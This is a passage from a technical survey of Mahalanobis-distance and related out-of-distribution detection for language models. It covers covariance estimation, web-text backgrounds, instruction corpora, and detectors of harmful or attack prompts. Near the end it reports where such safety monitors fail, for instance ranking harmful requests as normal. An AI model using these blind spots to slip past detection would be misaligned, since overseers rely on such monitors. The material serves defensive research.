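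In the earlier example, the cloud along the rising diagonal had variances of 9 and 1. Shrinkage with α = 0.1 changes them to 8.6 and 1.4. The text along the diagonal still scores about 2, while the score of the text across it falls from 18 to about 13. In a direction where the corpus has no variance, shrinkage raises the variance to one tenth of the average. Shrinkage therefore also adds a constant, but one that scales with the average variance of the data.

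Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much the covariance estimate matters. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognize 12 kinds of user request from five examples of each. The AUROC for detecting other kinds of request was 0.85 when they estimated the covariance matrix from those 60 examples, and 0.99 when they used the same network but estimated the matrix from about 30,000 examples. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples, fewer than the hidden state's 768 dimensions.

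Shrinkage with α = 0.1 recovered much of this loss without extra data. On a version of the dataset with only three kinds of request (15 examples), it raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.95. On another dataset, which had 1,500 examples, the AUROC was 0.96 with or without shrinkage. Talur and colleagues also tried the Ledoit–Wolf method, which chooses α by minimizing the expected squared error of the covariance estimate. It did about as well as the fixed value.

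Even a matrix that kept each coordinate's variance and dropped all correlations did almost as well as shrinkage in most of these tests. This is surprising because, in the diagonal cloud, dropping the correlations would give both texts the same score of 3.6. With very few examples, the estimated correlations are probably so noisy that dropping them does little harm. A chat model has more than five times as many dimensions as RoBERTa and no such fine-tuning, so its best α may be very different.

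Principal component analysis (PCA) instead discards dimensions. It finds the directions in which the reference corpus varies most, and the engineer keeps only the first few. *Act, Think or Abstain* keeps 64 directions, which account for 95% of the variance. A thousand texts are more than enough to estimate 64 variances.

PCA may discard the directions that best reveal unusual texts. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this with their image classifier, whose features had 512 dimensions. Using only the nine directions with the most variance, they could classify the pictures with 94.1% accuracy, compared with 20.5% using only the other 503. But distance in those 503 directions was better for detecting foreign pictures, with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.88 for distance in the first nine.

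Directions with little variance can be the most useful for detection, but estimation errors from a small corpus distort their variances most. Shrinkage keeps those directions and reduces their influence, so it seems a better starting point than PCA when the reference corpus is small, though a larger corpus would be better than either.

A few outliers can also pull the mean towards themselves and stretch the covariance. Yoo and colleagues developed robust density estimation (RDE) to limit this effect, and Vashurin and colleagues later included it in their benchmark. RDE first reduces the number of dimensions with kernel PCA, which can follow curved patterns. It then searches for the subset of texts whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which is roughly the most compact group, and fits the Gaussian to that subset. The reduction has to come first because the covariance matrix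 of any subset with fewer texts than dimensions has a determinant of zero.

Yoo and colleagues used RDE to detect texts in which an attacker had swapped words to fool a classifier. RDE had the highest AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model. Their training data were all of one kind, so the outliers were probably noise. In a reference corpus for a chat model, the outliers may be good texts of a less common kind. Suppose that 90% of a corpus resembles the instruction data in the worked example and 10% consists of medical questions. A Gaussian fitted to the whole corpus gives the medical prompt a score of 4.2. If the robust method discarded the medical questions, the score would return to 9. The engineer included those questions so that the system would accept them, and discarding them would defeat that purpose.

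### Why new texts score higher than the reference texts

Even a corpus with more texts than dimensions gives misleadingly low scores to its own texts, because the mean and covariance estimated from them fit them better than they fit new texts from the same source.

Most of the discrepancy comes from inverting the covariance matrix. Suppose the true variance in some direction is 1 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The estimate is right on average, but its inverse is either 2 or 0.67, which averages 1.33. For Gaussian data, Mattera gives the exact size of this effect in d dimensions with n texts:

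average of the estimated Σ⁻¹ = (n − 1)/(n − d − 2) × true Σ⁻¹

This holds when n is greater than d + 2. A new text also differs from the estimated mean slightly more than from the true one, which adds a factor of 1 + 1/n. Hartlap and colleagues show that the errors in the mean and the covariance are independent for Gaussian data, so the two factors multiply. The average score of a new text from the same source is therefore

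d × (1 + 1/n) × (n − 1)/(n − d − 2)

The factor 1 + 1/n has a negligible effect for any corpus large enough for the formula to apply to a chat model. With 4,096 dimensions, the reference texts have an average score of about 4,096, and new texts of the same kind score as follows.

| Reference texts | Inflation | Average score of new texts |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5.5 | 22,700 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 6,900 |
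| 100,000 | 1.04 | 4,270 |

With 5,000 reference texts, none of them can score above 4,998, however odd it is. An engineer who set the threshold from those scores would flag almost every new text, including ordinary ones. Even the 10,000 articles that Ren and colleagues used would inflate scores by 70% in a model with 4,096 dimensions. Saghir used only nine features and at least 200 reference texts, for which the formula gives an inflation of about 5%. Reaching 5% with 4,096 dimensions would require more than 80,000 texts.

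Astronomers correct for this by multiplying the inverse covariance by (n − d − 2)/(n − 1). This fixes the average score, but it scales every score equally, so the ranking doesn't change. The errors in individual directions also remain. As Mattera points out, correcting those requires changing the structure of the matrix, for example by shrinkage.

The formula is also only a guide, because hidden states are not exactly Gaussian and reference corpora often contain near-duplicates, which add less information than the same number of distinct texts. It is more reliable to keep some of the reference corpus out of the fit and set the threshold on those texts. If the engineer is willing to flag 5% of normal texts, the threshold is the score that 5% of the held-out texts exceed. This works for any method of estimating the covariance, as long as the texts used for fitting include no near-copies of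 the held-out ones.

### The same texts in a different representation

More data would eventually remove these estimation errors. But Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect density estimate does not determine which texts are unusual, because density depends on how the texts are represented.

Suppose a single coordinate x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x. A text at x = 0.2 has a density of 0.4 and a text at x = 0.8 has a density of 1.6, so the first looks more unusual. Describing the same texts by z = x⁴ loses no information, since x can be recovered from z, but it squeezes the low values together and spreads the high ones apart. Density rises where points move closer together, so the text at x = 0.2 now has a density of 12.5 and the text at x = 0.8 has a density of 0.78. Their ranking has reversed, although the texts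 and their probabilities are the same.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that changing the representation can give the points any densities, including the same density everywhere. Their result also covers typicality tests, which flag texts with unusually high or unusually low density. Such tests exist because in many dimensions almost no reference text lies near the centre. With 4,096 dimensions, Gaussian reference texts score around 4,096, and a score of 0 would be extremely unusual.

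Rotating, stretching or shifting the hidden states leaves every Mahalanobis distance the same, provided the Gaussian is fitted again. But each layer of a language model does more than rotate, stretch or shift them, so using a middle layer instead of the last one can change which texts look unusual, even with the same reference corpus and unlimited data.

Le Lan and Dinh conclude that density-based detection relies on unstated assumptions about what makes something an anomaly, and that researchers should state them. For a chat model, those assumptions include the choice of corpus, layer and pooling method. An engineer who changes any of these has to set the threshold again and recheck the ranking.

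## Web text as the reference, or as a background to subtract

Most of a chat model's training text comes from web pages, and anyone can download large collections of them, so an engineer who cannot get the model's actual training data can use web text instead. If web text is the reference corpus, a prompt that resembles web pages scores low. The engineer can also use web text as a background corpus and subtract the distance to it, in which case resembling web pages raises the score.

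### Web text as the standard of normality

Hofmann and colleagues ran an experiment close to the first use, with web text as the reference. They used Pythia-160M, a small language model pretrained on a public text collection called the Pile. Like most chat models, Pythia is decoder-only, meaning that a single network reads a text and continues it. They fitted the Mahalanobis distance (MD) to the model's hidden states on the Pile and tested whether five other kinds of text scored higher. The table gives the AUROCs for MD, perplexity, and their own method, AP-OOD, which learns how much weight to give each token instead of averaging all tokens equally.

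| Test texts | MD | Perplexity | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from the forum 4chan | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Company annual reports | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Articles on long Covid | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Clinical records | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Tweets | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

MD ranked the 4chan posts as more normal than the Pile. The Pile mixes many kinds of text, so a single Gaussian fitted to it may be wide enough to include the posts. The corpus can't be the only problem, though, because AP-OOD reached 0.88 with the same corpus. Even AP-OOD would be little help in practice, because at a threshold that accepts 95% of Pile text, it still accepted 88% of the 4chan posts, compared with 93% for MD.

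Pythia-160M is tiny by current standards and has no chat training, so the numbers may not hold for a modern chat model. A chat model would also have the problem shown in the two-coordinate example, where the chat format accounted for nearly all of a prompt's distance from web text.

### Subtracting a background

The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) uses two Gaussians, each with its own mean and covariance:

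RMD(h) = MD_ref(h) − MD_bg(h)

A high RMD means a text fits the reference corpus much worse than it fits the background. With instruction data as the reference and web text as the background, the three example texts score as follows.

| Text | MD to instruction data | MD to web text | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat prompt (0, 0) | 0 | 16 | −16 |
| Medical chat prompt (0, 3) | 9 | 17 | −8 |
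| Everyday web page (4, 0) | 64 | 0 | 64 |

The two prompts rank in the same order as with the instruction data alone, and the gap between them has barely changed. The subtraction makes little difference in two dimensions, but it becomes useful when a model has thousands of directions and most of them are irrelevant to the question.

The idea of subtracting a background comes from *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), which treats every input as a mixture of general background features and features specific to the normal data. If a model of the normal data and a background model fit the general features equally well, dividing one probability by the other cancels those features' contribution. The paper's background model was trained on altered copies of the normal inputs, so it did not need a second dataset.

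Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, applied the idea to image and text classifiers. They measured the distance to the nearest class and subtracted the distance to a Gaussian fitted to all the training data, ignoring class labels. In one test, the normal pictures came from CIFAR-100 and the foreign ones from CIFAR-10, a similar collection of small photographs. The foreign pictures were clearly farther away only in the 120 directions with the most variance. Both kinds of picture were about equally far out in the remaining directions, and the sum of those contributions obscured the difference. Subtracting the background nearly eliminated those contributions and raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81.

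This seems to conflict with Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that low-variance directions work best for detection. The test images probably explain the difference. Kamoi and Kobayashi used photographs of house numbers, which look very different from most photographs of objects, while CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 differ mainly in which objects they show.

A good background has to match the reference corpus in whatever the engineer wants the score to ignore, as the worked example shows. In 4,096 dimensions, MD to the instruction data separated medical prompts from reference prompts with an AUROC of only about 0.53. If web text has the same mean and variance as the instruction data in the 4,094 directions other than form and subject, subtracting the background cancels those directions and raises the AUROC to about 0.84. If the standard deviation of web text is instead 10% larger in each of those directions,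 they cancel only partly and the AUROC is about 0.63.

Subtraction also helps less after fine-tuning. Ren, Fort and colleagues tested BERT on a dataset of requests to a digital assistant. Before fine-tuning, RMD raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.92. After fine-tuning on the request types, the AUROC was 0.98 with or without subtraction. A chat model has not been fine-tuned on the engineer's categories, so it is probably closer to BERT before fine-tuning.

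### What the difference between two distances means

RMD is a likelihood ratio in disguise. Writing out the log densities of the two Gaussians and subtracting one from the other gives

log p_bg(h) − log p_ref(h) = ½ [MD_ref(h) − MD_bg(h)] + ½ log(|Σ_ref| / |Σ_bg|)

and therefore

RMD(h) = 2 log [p_bg(h) / p_ref(h)] + log(|Σ_bg| / |Σ_ref|)

The last term is the same for every text, so ranking texts by RMD ranks them by how much more probable they are under the background than under the reference.

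*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) justifies such a ratio with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. The lemma implies that if abnormal texts came from the background distribution, no other score could separate them better from normal ones. Choosing a background therefore means guessing what abnormal texts will look like, and even using none amounts to assuming that they are spread evenly over all possibilities.

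The constant matters when interpreting a single score. In the example, the determinants are 0.25 for the instruction data and 9 for web text, so a text that is equally probable under both has an RMD of log 36, or about 3.6. Ren and colleagues suggest that a negative RMD indicates a relatively normal text and a positive one an out-of-distribution text, which would make this text out-of-distribution. The offset can be much larger in many dimensions. If the background had the same mean as the reference and a 10% larger standard deviation in each of 4,096 directions, ordinary reference texts would have an average RMD of about +711. The threshold should therefore come from held-out reference texts, as it does for MD.

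If both corpora have the same covariance matrix Σ, the squared terms in h cancel and RMD becomes linear:

RMD(h) = 2(μ_bg − μ_ref)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + constant

A linear classifier, such as logistic regression, has the same mathematical form, and its score depends only on a text's position along a single direction. If the instruction data and web text shared variances of 0.625 for form and 5 for subject, the RMD would be 12.8 × form − 25.6. Both chat prompts would score −25.6 and the web page 25.6. The subject would have no effect, because the two corpora have the same average subject.

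With separate covariance matrices, RMD can respond to differences in any direction where the spreads differ, but it can also make unusual texts look normal. Suppose the reference corpus and the background have the same mean, but in some direction the reference has a variance of 4 and the background has a variance of 1. A text that deviates from the mean by 6 in that direction adds 36/4 = 9 to the reference distance and 36 to the background distance, so its RMD falls by 27. Larger deviations lower the RMD even further. RMD avoids this problem only if the background varies at least as much as the reference in every direction.

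### Summaries and translations

Ren and colleagues were the first to use web text as the background for a model that writes text. For the BBC summarizer, they fitted one Gaussian to 10,000 XSum articles and another to 10,000 documents from C4, a large English dataset from the web archive Common Crawl. They also trained a translation model on English–French sentences from WMT15, a collection made for a translation competition. For that model, they used 100,000 examples from WMT15 as the reference and 100,000 from ParaCrawl, a web crawl of translated sentences, as the background. The table shows AUROCs for some of their test sets.

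| Test set | Input MD | Input RMD | Output MD | Output RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Summarization** | | | | |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 publishers | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| **Translation** | | | | |
| News from another year | 0.534 | 0.798 | 0.609 | 0.786 |
| Medical texts | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.784 | 0.845 |
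| The Koran | 0.737 | 0.957 | 0.838 | 0.939 |
| Legal texts | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.482 | 0.355 |

Subtraction helped most when the test texts resembled the reference corpus, as with news from other publishers. It could hardly improve the results on dialogues, which were already nearly perfect. Legal texts were the exception, since RMD ranked them as more normal than text from the model's own domain.

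For the output scores, Ren and colleagues used XSum's human-written summaries as the reference. C4 documents come without summaries, so they had the model summarize them and fitted the background to the results. This also helps because a model trained to summarize BBC articles is likely to write poor summaries of random web pages, so the background contains the kinds of failure that the score should catch.

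But the two sets of outputs then differ in authorship as well as subject. People wrote the reference summaries, while the model wrote the background summaries and every summary to be scored. Part of the contrast may therefore be between human and machine writing.

Hofmann and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 and found a similar input MD score for CNN and Daily Mail articles (0.69), but their output MD scored only 0.63, compared with 0.94 in the original. With RMD, the output score rose to 0.93. They used ten times as many reference articles as the original, and they seem to have fitted the output distance to model-generated summaries instead of human-written ones. Either change could explain the drop. If authorship is the reason, the original output MD scored well largely because it was fitted to human-written summaries, a choice unrelated to web text.

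The scores are also meant to predict output quality, not only to tell datasets apart. Ren and colleagues had people rate 100 summaries from each of four datasets and compared the ratings with the scores using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Across all the summaries, input MD reached 0.328 and input RMD 0.336, so the subtraction hardly improved the prediction of quality. Within the BBC articles, input RMD's correlation was only 0.015. It could indicate that summaries of dialogues were likely to be worse than summaries of news, but it gave almost no information about which news summaries were bad. For translation, where an automatic measure supplied the quality scores, subtraction raised the overall correlation from 0.007 to 0.195. Perplexity did better, at 0.286, and a combination of perplexity and input RMD reached 0.361.

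A logistic regression trained to distinguish XSum from C4 shows that a score can detect a change in source well but predict summary quality poorly. Its input score separated CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.828 for RMD, but its correlation with the human ratings was only 0.233. It gave other publishers' articles much the same scores as casual dialogues, although their summaries differed widely in quality. On a 5-point scale, summaries averaged 3.5 for BBC articles, about 3.1 for other publishers' articles and 1.9 for dialogues. RMD scored the other publishers' articles between the BBC articles and the dialogues.

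### ParaCrawl against C4

Ren and colleagues recommend making the background as general as possible. To test how much the choice matters, they replaced ParaCrawl with C4 split into sentences for the translation model. The table shows the effect on input RMD.

| Test set | ParaCrawl | C4 sentences | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| News from another year | 0.798 | 0.833 | +0.035 |
| News discussions, development set | 0.866 | 0.916 | +0.050 |
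| News discussions, test set | 0.863 | 0.911 | +0.048 |
| Medical texts | 0.840 | 0.811 | −0.029 |
| The Koran | 0.957 | 0.954 | −0.003 |
| Computing texts | 0.959 | 0.924 | −0.035 |
| Subtitles | 0.969 | 0.985 | +0.016 |
| Reddit comments | 0.943 | 0.953 | +0.010 |
| Legal texts | 0.389 | 0.269 | −0.120 |

They conclude that the method is robust to the choice of background. This is fair for eight of the nine test sets, where no AUROC moved by more than 0.05. They report that ParaCrawl did slightly better on the medical, Koran and computing texts and C4 on the others, but overlook the legal texts, where the AUROC fell by 0.12, from a mildly reversed ranking to a strongly reversed one. The logistic regression's AUROC fell further, from 0.485 to 0.285.

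The test was also easy, because ParaCrawl and C4 are both broad web crawls. It shows that one web crawl can usually replace another, but gives no information about a background of conversations, code or fiction.

Legal texts had about the same MD as normal sentences, so their low RMD probably means that they lie farther from web text than normal sentences do. This can happen when a text is on the opposite side of the reference corpus from the background. In the worked example, the lowest possible RMD is −21.3, for a text with a form of −1.33. This text is 2.7 standard deviations from the average instruction prompt, so MD alone would flag it. But it is even less like a web page than an ordinary prompt is, so RMD rates it as more normal than the average prompt.

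The low scores on legal texts are a failure if the engineer wants to detect text from outside the training source, but not if the goal is to find poor translations. The model translated legal texts better than anything else in the study, with an average of 0.781 on BLEURT, an automatic quality measure that runs from 0 to 1. Held-out sentences from its own training source averaged 0.674. C4 was therefore the better background for finding poor translations. The 2014 news texts show the opposite problem. RMD distinguished them fairly well from the training source, with an AUROC of 0.798, but their translations averaged 0.731, which is also better than the held-out ones, so flagging them was wrong as a warning of bad output.

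The reversal recurred when Hofmann and colleagues trained a new translation model on the same data and again used ParaCrawl as the background. Subtraction lowered the input AUROC for legal texts from 0.60 with MD alone to 0.30. It also lowered the AUROC for medical texts from 0.79 to 0.67 and for computing texts from 0.93 to 0.88, although Ren and colleagues had found clear gains on both. The average over eight test sets still rose from 0.71 to 0.79. An engineer can therefore expect a background to help on average, but can't count on it for a particular kind of text.

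### What carries over to chat models

These experiments used encoder-decoder models. Ren and colleagues expected the method to work for decoder-only models too, but did not test it. Later work has mostly kept the same background. Vazhentsev and colleagues gave C4 as an example background when they extended RMD to single tokens, and Agnimo and colleagues used part of C4 to score the answers of three chat models. A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that compared several backgrounds for RMD on a decoder-only model.

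An engineer who subtracts web text still needs a reference corpus, and must choose the web corpus too. That second corpus needs enough texts to estimate the extra covariance matrix. Hofmann and colleagues needed at least 1,024 C4 documents to compute RMD for the summarizer, and many chat models have hidden states several times as large as the summarizer's.

C4 documents were a natural contrast for news articles, since both are continuous prose. A chat prompt often differs from both in length and almost always in format, because special markers surround each turn. If the engineer runs C4 through a chat model as plain documents, the largest difference between reference and background may be the chat format. This matters when a user pastes in a long web article and asks for a summary, which is one of the most ordinary uses of a chat model. If nine tenths of the tokens come from the article,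 averaging might put the prompt at a form of 3.6 in the worked example, where the RMD is 51.7, and the score would flag it.

Some conversational features, such as the number of turns or the way a user refers to an earlier answer, may also vary widely among prompts but hardly at all in C4. Under these conditions, a strange text can get a low RMD. Placing each C4 document inside a user's turn would remove part of the difference in format, but the document would still be a web page rather than a question.

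For answer scores, the summarizer had a defined task when given a C4 document. A chat model given a web page without instructions might summarize it, comment on it or ask what the user wants. The background would then consist largely of responses to the missing request, not the errors the engineer wants to catch.

C4 has a similar role in AP-OOD. The method can train on normal texts alone, or it can also use C4 documents as examples of abnormal text and learn to give them large distances. With 10,000 C4 documents, the input AUROC for CNN and Daily Mail articles rose from 0.975 to 0.999. Hofmann and colleagues also used C4 to choose the settings for the version trained only on normal texts, so that version was not entirely independent of C4. They warn that the outlier data determine where the method draws its boundary, which may be in the wrong place if real abnormal inputs differ from those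 data.

RMD and AP-OOD both use C4 to represent unfamiliar text, but a chat model has usually seen an enormous amount of similar text in pretraining. A high RMD against C4 therefore shows only that the text is more like the web than like the reference corpus, not that the model lacks experience with text like it. This can help an operator restrict a service to a narrow task, but it is weak evidence that the model's answer will be wrong.

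Zhang and colleagues come closest to comparing backgrounds on large decoder-only models, although they use text probabilities instead of hidden states. They fine-tune a model on normal texts, then score a new text by dividing its probability under the original base model by its probability under the fine-tuned version. The base model serves as the background, so they don't need to collect a second corpus. In their spam tests, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on legitimate messages and tried three kinds of background. The table gives the AUROCs for detecting spam.

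| Messages | No background | Base model | Base model fine-tuned on spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| Enron emails | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 |

The general background helped a lot with the Enron emails but hurt with the text messages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the text-message spam broke the base model's underlying assumption that abnormal texts are still ordinary language. Spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters, so the base model also assigns their messages low probability. A background made from actual spam worked on all three datasets, but it requires examples of what the engineer wants to catch, and a chat service rarely has a full set.

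The ratio worked less well on short questions. With a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for mathematics, the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.13 when the foreign inputs were yes-or-no questions on general knowledge. The ratio for the model's answer had an AUROC of 0.61. Zhang and colleagues argue that questions are often too short to be informative, whereas a mathematics model's answer to a general question tends to be visibly absurd. A general-purpose chat model would answer most such questions sensibly, so its answers would probably not reveal foreign inputs in this way.

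For a chat model, one could also use broad instruction data as the background and a narrower corpus as the reference, so that both share the chat format. In the worked example, an engineer building a medical assistant could use the medical questions as the reference and subtract either web text or instruction data.

| Text | RMD, web text subtracted | RMD, instruction data subtracted |
|---|---|---|
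| Medical chat prompt (0, 3) | −17 | −9 |
| Everyday chat prompt (0, 0) | 20 | 36 |
| Everyday web page (4, 0) | 100 | 36 |
| Medical web page (4, 3) | 63 | −9 |

With web text subtracted, both web pages score far above the everyday prompt, so format affects the score more than subject does. With instruction data subtracted, only subject affects the score, because the two corpora have the same average format and the same variation in format. A patient who pastes in a page about their illness would no longer set off a warning, and neither would a medical web page sent by mistake with no question attached.

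## Instruction data as the reference

Instruction data can also serve as the reference corpus. The prompts are formatted like real requests, so the chat format no longer dominates the score as it does with web text. They also cover many tasks, which suits a model with no single intended use. In the three-corpora example, the everyday chat prompt scored below the threshold only when instruction data were the reference. But instruction collections vary widely, and an ordinary request in one can be unusual in another.

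### The candidate datasets

The table uses counts from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which compares several public collections with its own. Zhao and colleagues built theirs by offering free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. The other large log of real use, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), comes from a free website where people could talk to 25 models or compare two side by side.

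| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Date | Turns per conversation | Tokens per prompt | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | A language model | 2023 | 1.0 | 20 | 100% |
| Dolly | Experts | 2023 | 1.0 | 110 | 100% |
| OpenAssistant | Crowd contributors | 2023 | 2.3 | 33 | 56% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a model-comparison site | April–August 2023 | 2.0 | 70 | 78% |
| WildChat | Users of a free ChatGPT service | April 2023–April 2024 | 2.5 | 296 | 53% |

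Zhao and colleagues also tested how well each collection covers the others. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the opening prompts of one collection and measured how well it predicted those of another. The model trained on WildChat predicted OpenAssistant prompts better than any model not trained on OpenAssistant, and it came close to the best on Alpaca and Dolly. This is some reason to prefer WildChat for breadth, although the test used text probabilities, not hidden states.

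Logs of real use have their own biases. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models. Zheng and colleagues found that most of the questions were about coding and software, and that some groups of near-identical prompts had probably come from scripts. In a sample of English WildChat conversations, by contrast, 62% were requests for help with writing and similar tasks, and only 7% were about code.

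The logs also contain harmful requests. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6% of user turns in WildChat and 3% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, but almost none in Alpaca or Dolly. An engineer who wants such requests to stand out would have to remove them from the log before fitting the Gaussian, because even a small share limits how much they can raise the score. If texts of one kind make up a share p of the reference corpus and all differ from the rest in the same way, they increase the corpus's variance in that direction. However large the difference is, it then adds at most (1 − p)/p to the squared Mahalanobis distance (MD) at the centre of that group. For a share of 6%, the limit is about 16, which is small beside the standard deviation of about 90 among Gaussian reference scores in 4,096 dimensions.

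Most of these collections are also old. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic through the model-access service OpenRouter, reports that a prompt and its answer together averaged more than 5,400 tokens in late 2025, up from fewer than 2,000 in late 2023. Newer logs need checking. A later release of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only conversations from before September 2024 because later traffic has huge spikes, and much of it isn't conversation.

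*ShareChat* (2025) offers 142,808 conversations from several commercial chatbots, in 95 languages and with an average of 4.6 turns per conversation. Users chose to share these conversations publicly, which may make them unrepresentative in another way. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cautions that comparisons between ShareChat and WildChat mix differences in collection method, model version and other factors. If replacing one corpus with the other changes a density score, the engineer can't attribute the change to any single cause.

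### What "held-out" can mean

An engineer can always keep some texts out of the Gaussian's fit and use them to set the threshold. Finding texts that the chat model never trained on is harder, because developers often keep their instruction data private, as Zhao and colleagues point out. Public collections are also likely training material. Zhao's and Zheng's teams each fine-tuned Llama 2 models on parts of their own logs to show that the logs worked well as training data.

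Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* when they tested guard models, which flag unsafe conversations. It was hard to find failures that existing guard models had not been trained on, so they trained their own on a restricted dataset and checked that it did not contain the failures in their tests.

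Someone using an existing chat model can't do this, but they can use conversations recorded after the model's release. These cannot have been in its original training data, although very similar ones may have been. It is unclear whether this precaution makes much difference. If training on a prompt strongly affected its hidden states, new prompts would look unusual next to prompts from the training set even when the requests were the same. The tests on OLMo 2 described earlier suggest that the effect is small, but they mostly used output probabilities.

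### Applying the same chat template

A chat template is the fixed format that a chat model expects for a conversation. It marks the start and end of each turn, labels the speakers and often includes a system message with general instructions. Zheng and colleagues store each conversation as a list of messages labelled by role, without any model's markers, so the engineer has to apply the template of the model being tested to the reference texts. New inputs need the same template and system message.

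In the two-coordinate example, the instruction data have a standard deviation of 0.5 in form. If leaving out the template moved the whole reference corpus from a form of 0 to 1.5, new prompts with the template would lie three standard deviations from the centre on average. This would add 9 to their average score and put most of them above the threshold of 6. The ranking would also change, because a prompt that included some pasted web text and had a form of 1.5 would now look normal in form. The shift of 1.5 is invented, but an engineer can measure the real one by scoring the same prompts with and without the template.

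A mismatch could be even worse for a score that uses only the last token. Without the template, this token is usually a word or a question mark, but the template may end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn.

If the score is for a chat model's answers, the same model should write the reference answers. Nearly half of the conversations in Zheng and colleagues' dataset are with Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model, so they suggest regenerating answers with other models where necessary. G. and Lindsey's results on hidden-state movement suggest that a Gaussian fitted to Vicuna's answers might make another model's own answers look unusual.

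### Typical prompts as safe prompts

*Trust The Typical* uses instruction data to detect harmful prompts, on the theory that safe prompts are typical and harmful ones are not. Its reference corpus contains about 40,000 prompts in equal parts from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. The appendix lists a fourth source, Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a collection of conversations with preferred and rejected replies. The vectors come from sentence encoders, which are trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, rather than from the hidden states of a chat model.

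An illustration in the paper compares 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones. Euclidean distance from the mean of the safe texts separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.733, and MD with 0.944. The description does not mention held-out safe texts. If the safe texts were also used to estimate the covariance, their scores would be too low. With 10,000 texts and 1,024 dimensions, new texts from the same source would score about 11% higher. For Gaussian data, this difference alone would separate the fitted texts from equally safe new ones with an AUROC of about 0.96.

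MD did much worse in the paper's main experiments, which used a separate set of safe prompts for testing. Its AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.73 on six benchmarks of toxic text.

The paper's own method replaces the single distance with features based on neighbours. Each reference text has a neighbourhood, a ball that reaches as far as its kth-nearest fellow reference text. Each test text has a similar ball that reaches to its kth-nearest fellow test text. The method computes four numbers for every test text:

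- precision, which is 1 if the text lies in the neighbourhood of at least one reference text, and 0 otherwise
- density, which grows with the number of reference neighbourhoods that contain the text
- recall, the share of reference texts that lie in the test text's own neighbourhood
- coverage, which is 1 if at least one reference text lies in that neighbourhood, and 0 otherwise

Three encoders give 12 numbers per text. The method fits either a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of the normal data. AUROC levels off at about 0.90 with 1,000 reference prompts. The table compares the SVM version with MD on the encoder vectors.

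| Test | AUROC, neighbour features | AUROC, MD |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic text (6 benchmarks) | 0.96–0.99 | 0.62–0.73 |
| Harmful requests and attacks (6 benchmarks) | 0.58–0.96 | 0.22–0.54 |
| Over-refusal (1 benchmark) | 0.93 | not reported |
| Harmful prompts in 5 specialist domains | 0.96–1.00 | not reported |
| Toxic prompts in 14 languages | 0.98 | not reported |

On five of the six benchmarks of harmful requests, MD ranked the harmful prompts as more normal than the safe ones. Part of the reason is probably that many harmful requests are short, clear instructions, much like those in Alpaca.

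The neighbour features did far better on toxic text, but two of them, recall and coverage, depend on which other texts are in the test batch. Toxic comments from one benchmark tend to resemble each other, so their neighbourhoods are small and contain few reference texts. A chat service that scores prompts as they arrive would not have a batch of similar harmful prompts. With only precision and density, AUROCs on four benchmarks fell from above 0.99 to 0.95–0.97.

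The drop looks larger in the paper's error rate, which rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%. The paper defines this rate as the share of safe prompts flagged when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones. But the reported values match whole-number fractions of the harmful test sets, such as 133 of 600 and 2 of 46, so they appear to be the share of harmful prompts that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of safe ones.

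The paper also reports poor results for relative Mahalanobis distance, with AUROCs of 0.56–0.65 on toxic text. These results have little bearing on the web-text backgrounds discussed earlier, because both Gaussians described the same population. The reference Gaussian was fitted to a random subset of the safe prompts and the background Gaussian to all of them, so subtracting one distance from the other left little besides estimation error.

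### Results with a chat model's hidden states

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) provide the missing test on chat models. They took the hidden state at the last token of each model's own reply, from a middle or later layer. Their reference corpus of about 206,000 safe examples combined instruction data, general test questions and the safe parts of the safety benchmarks.

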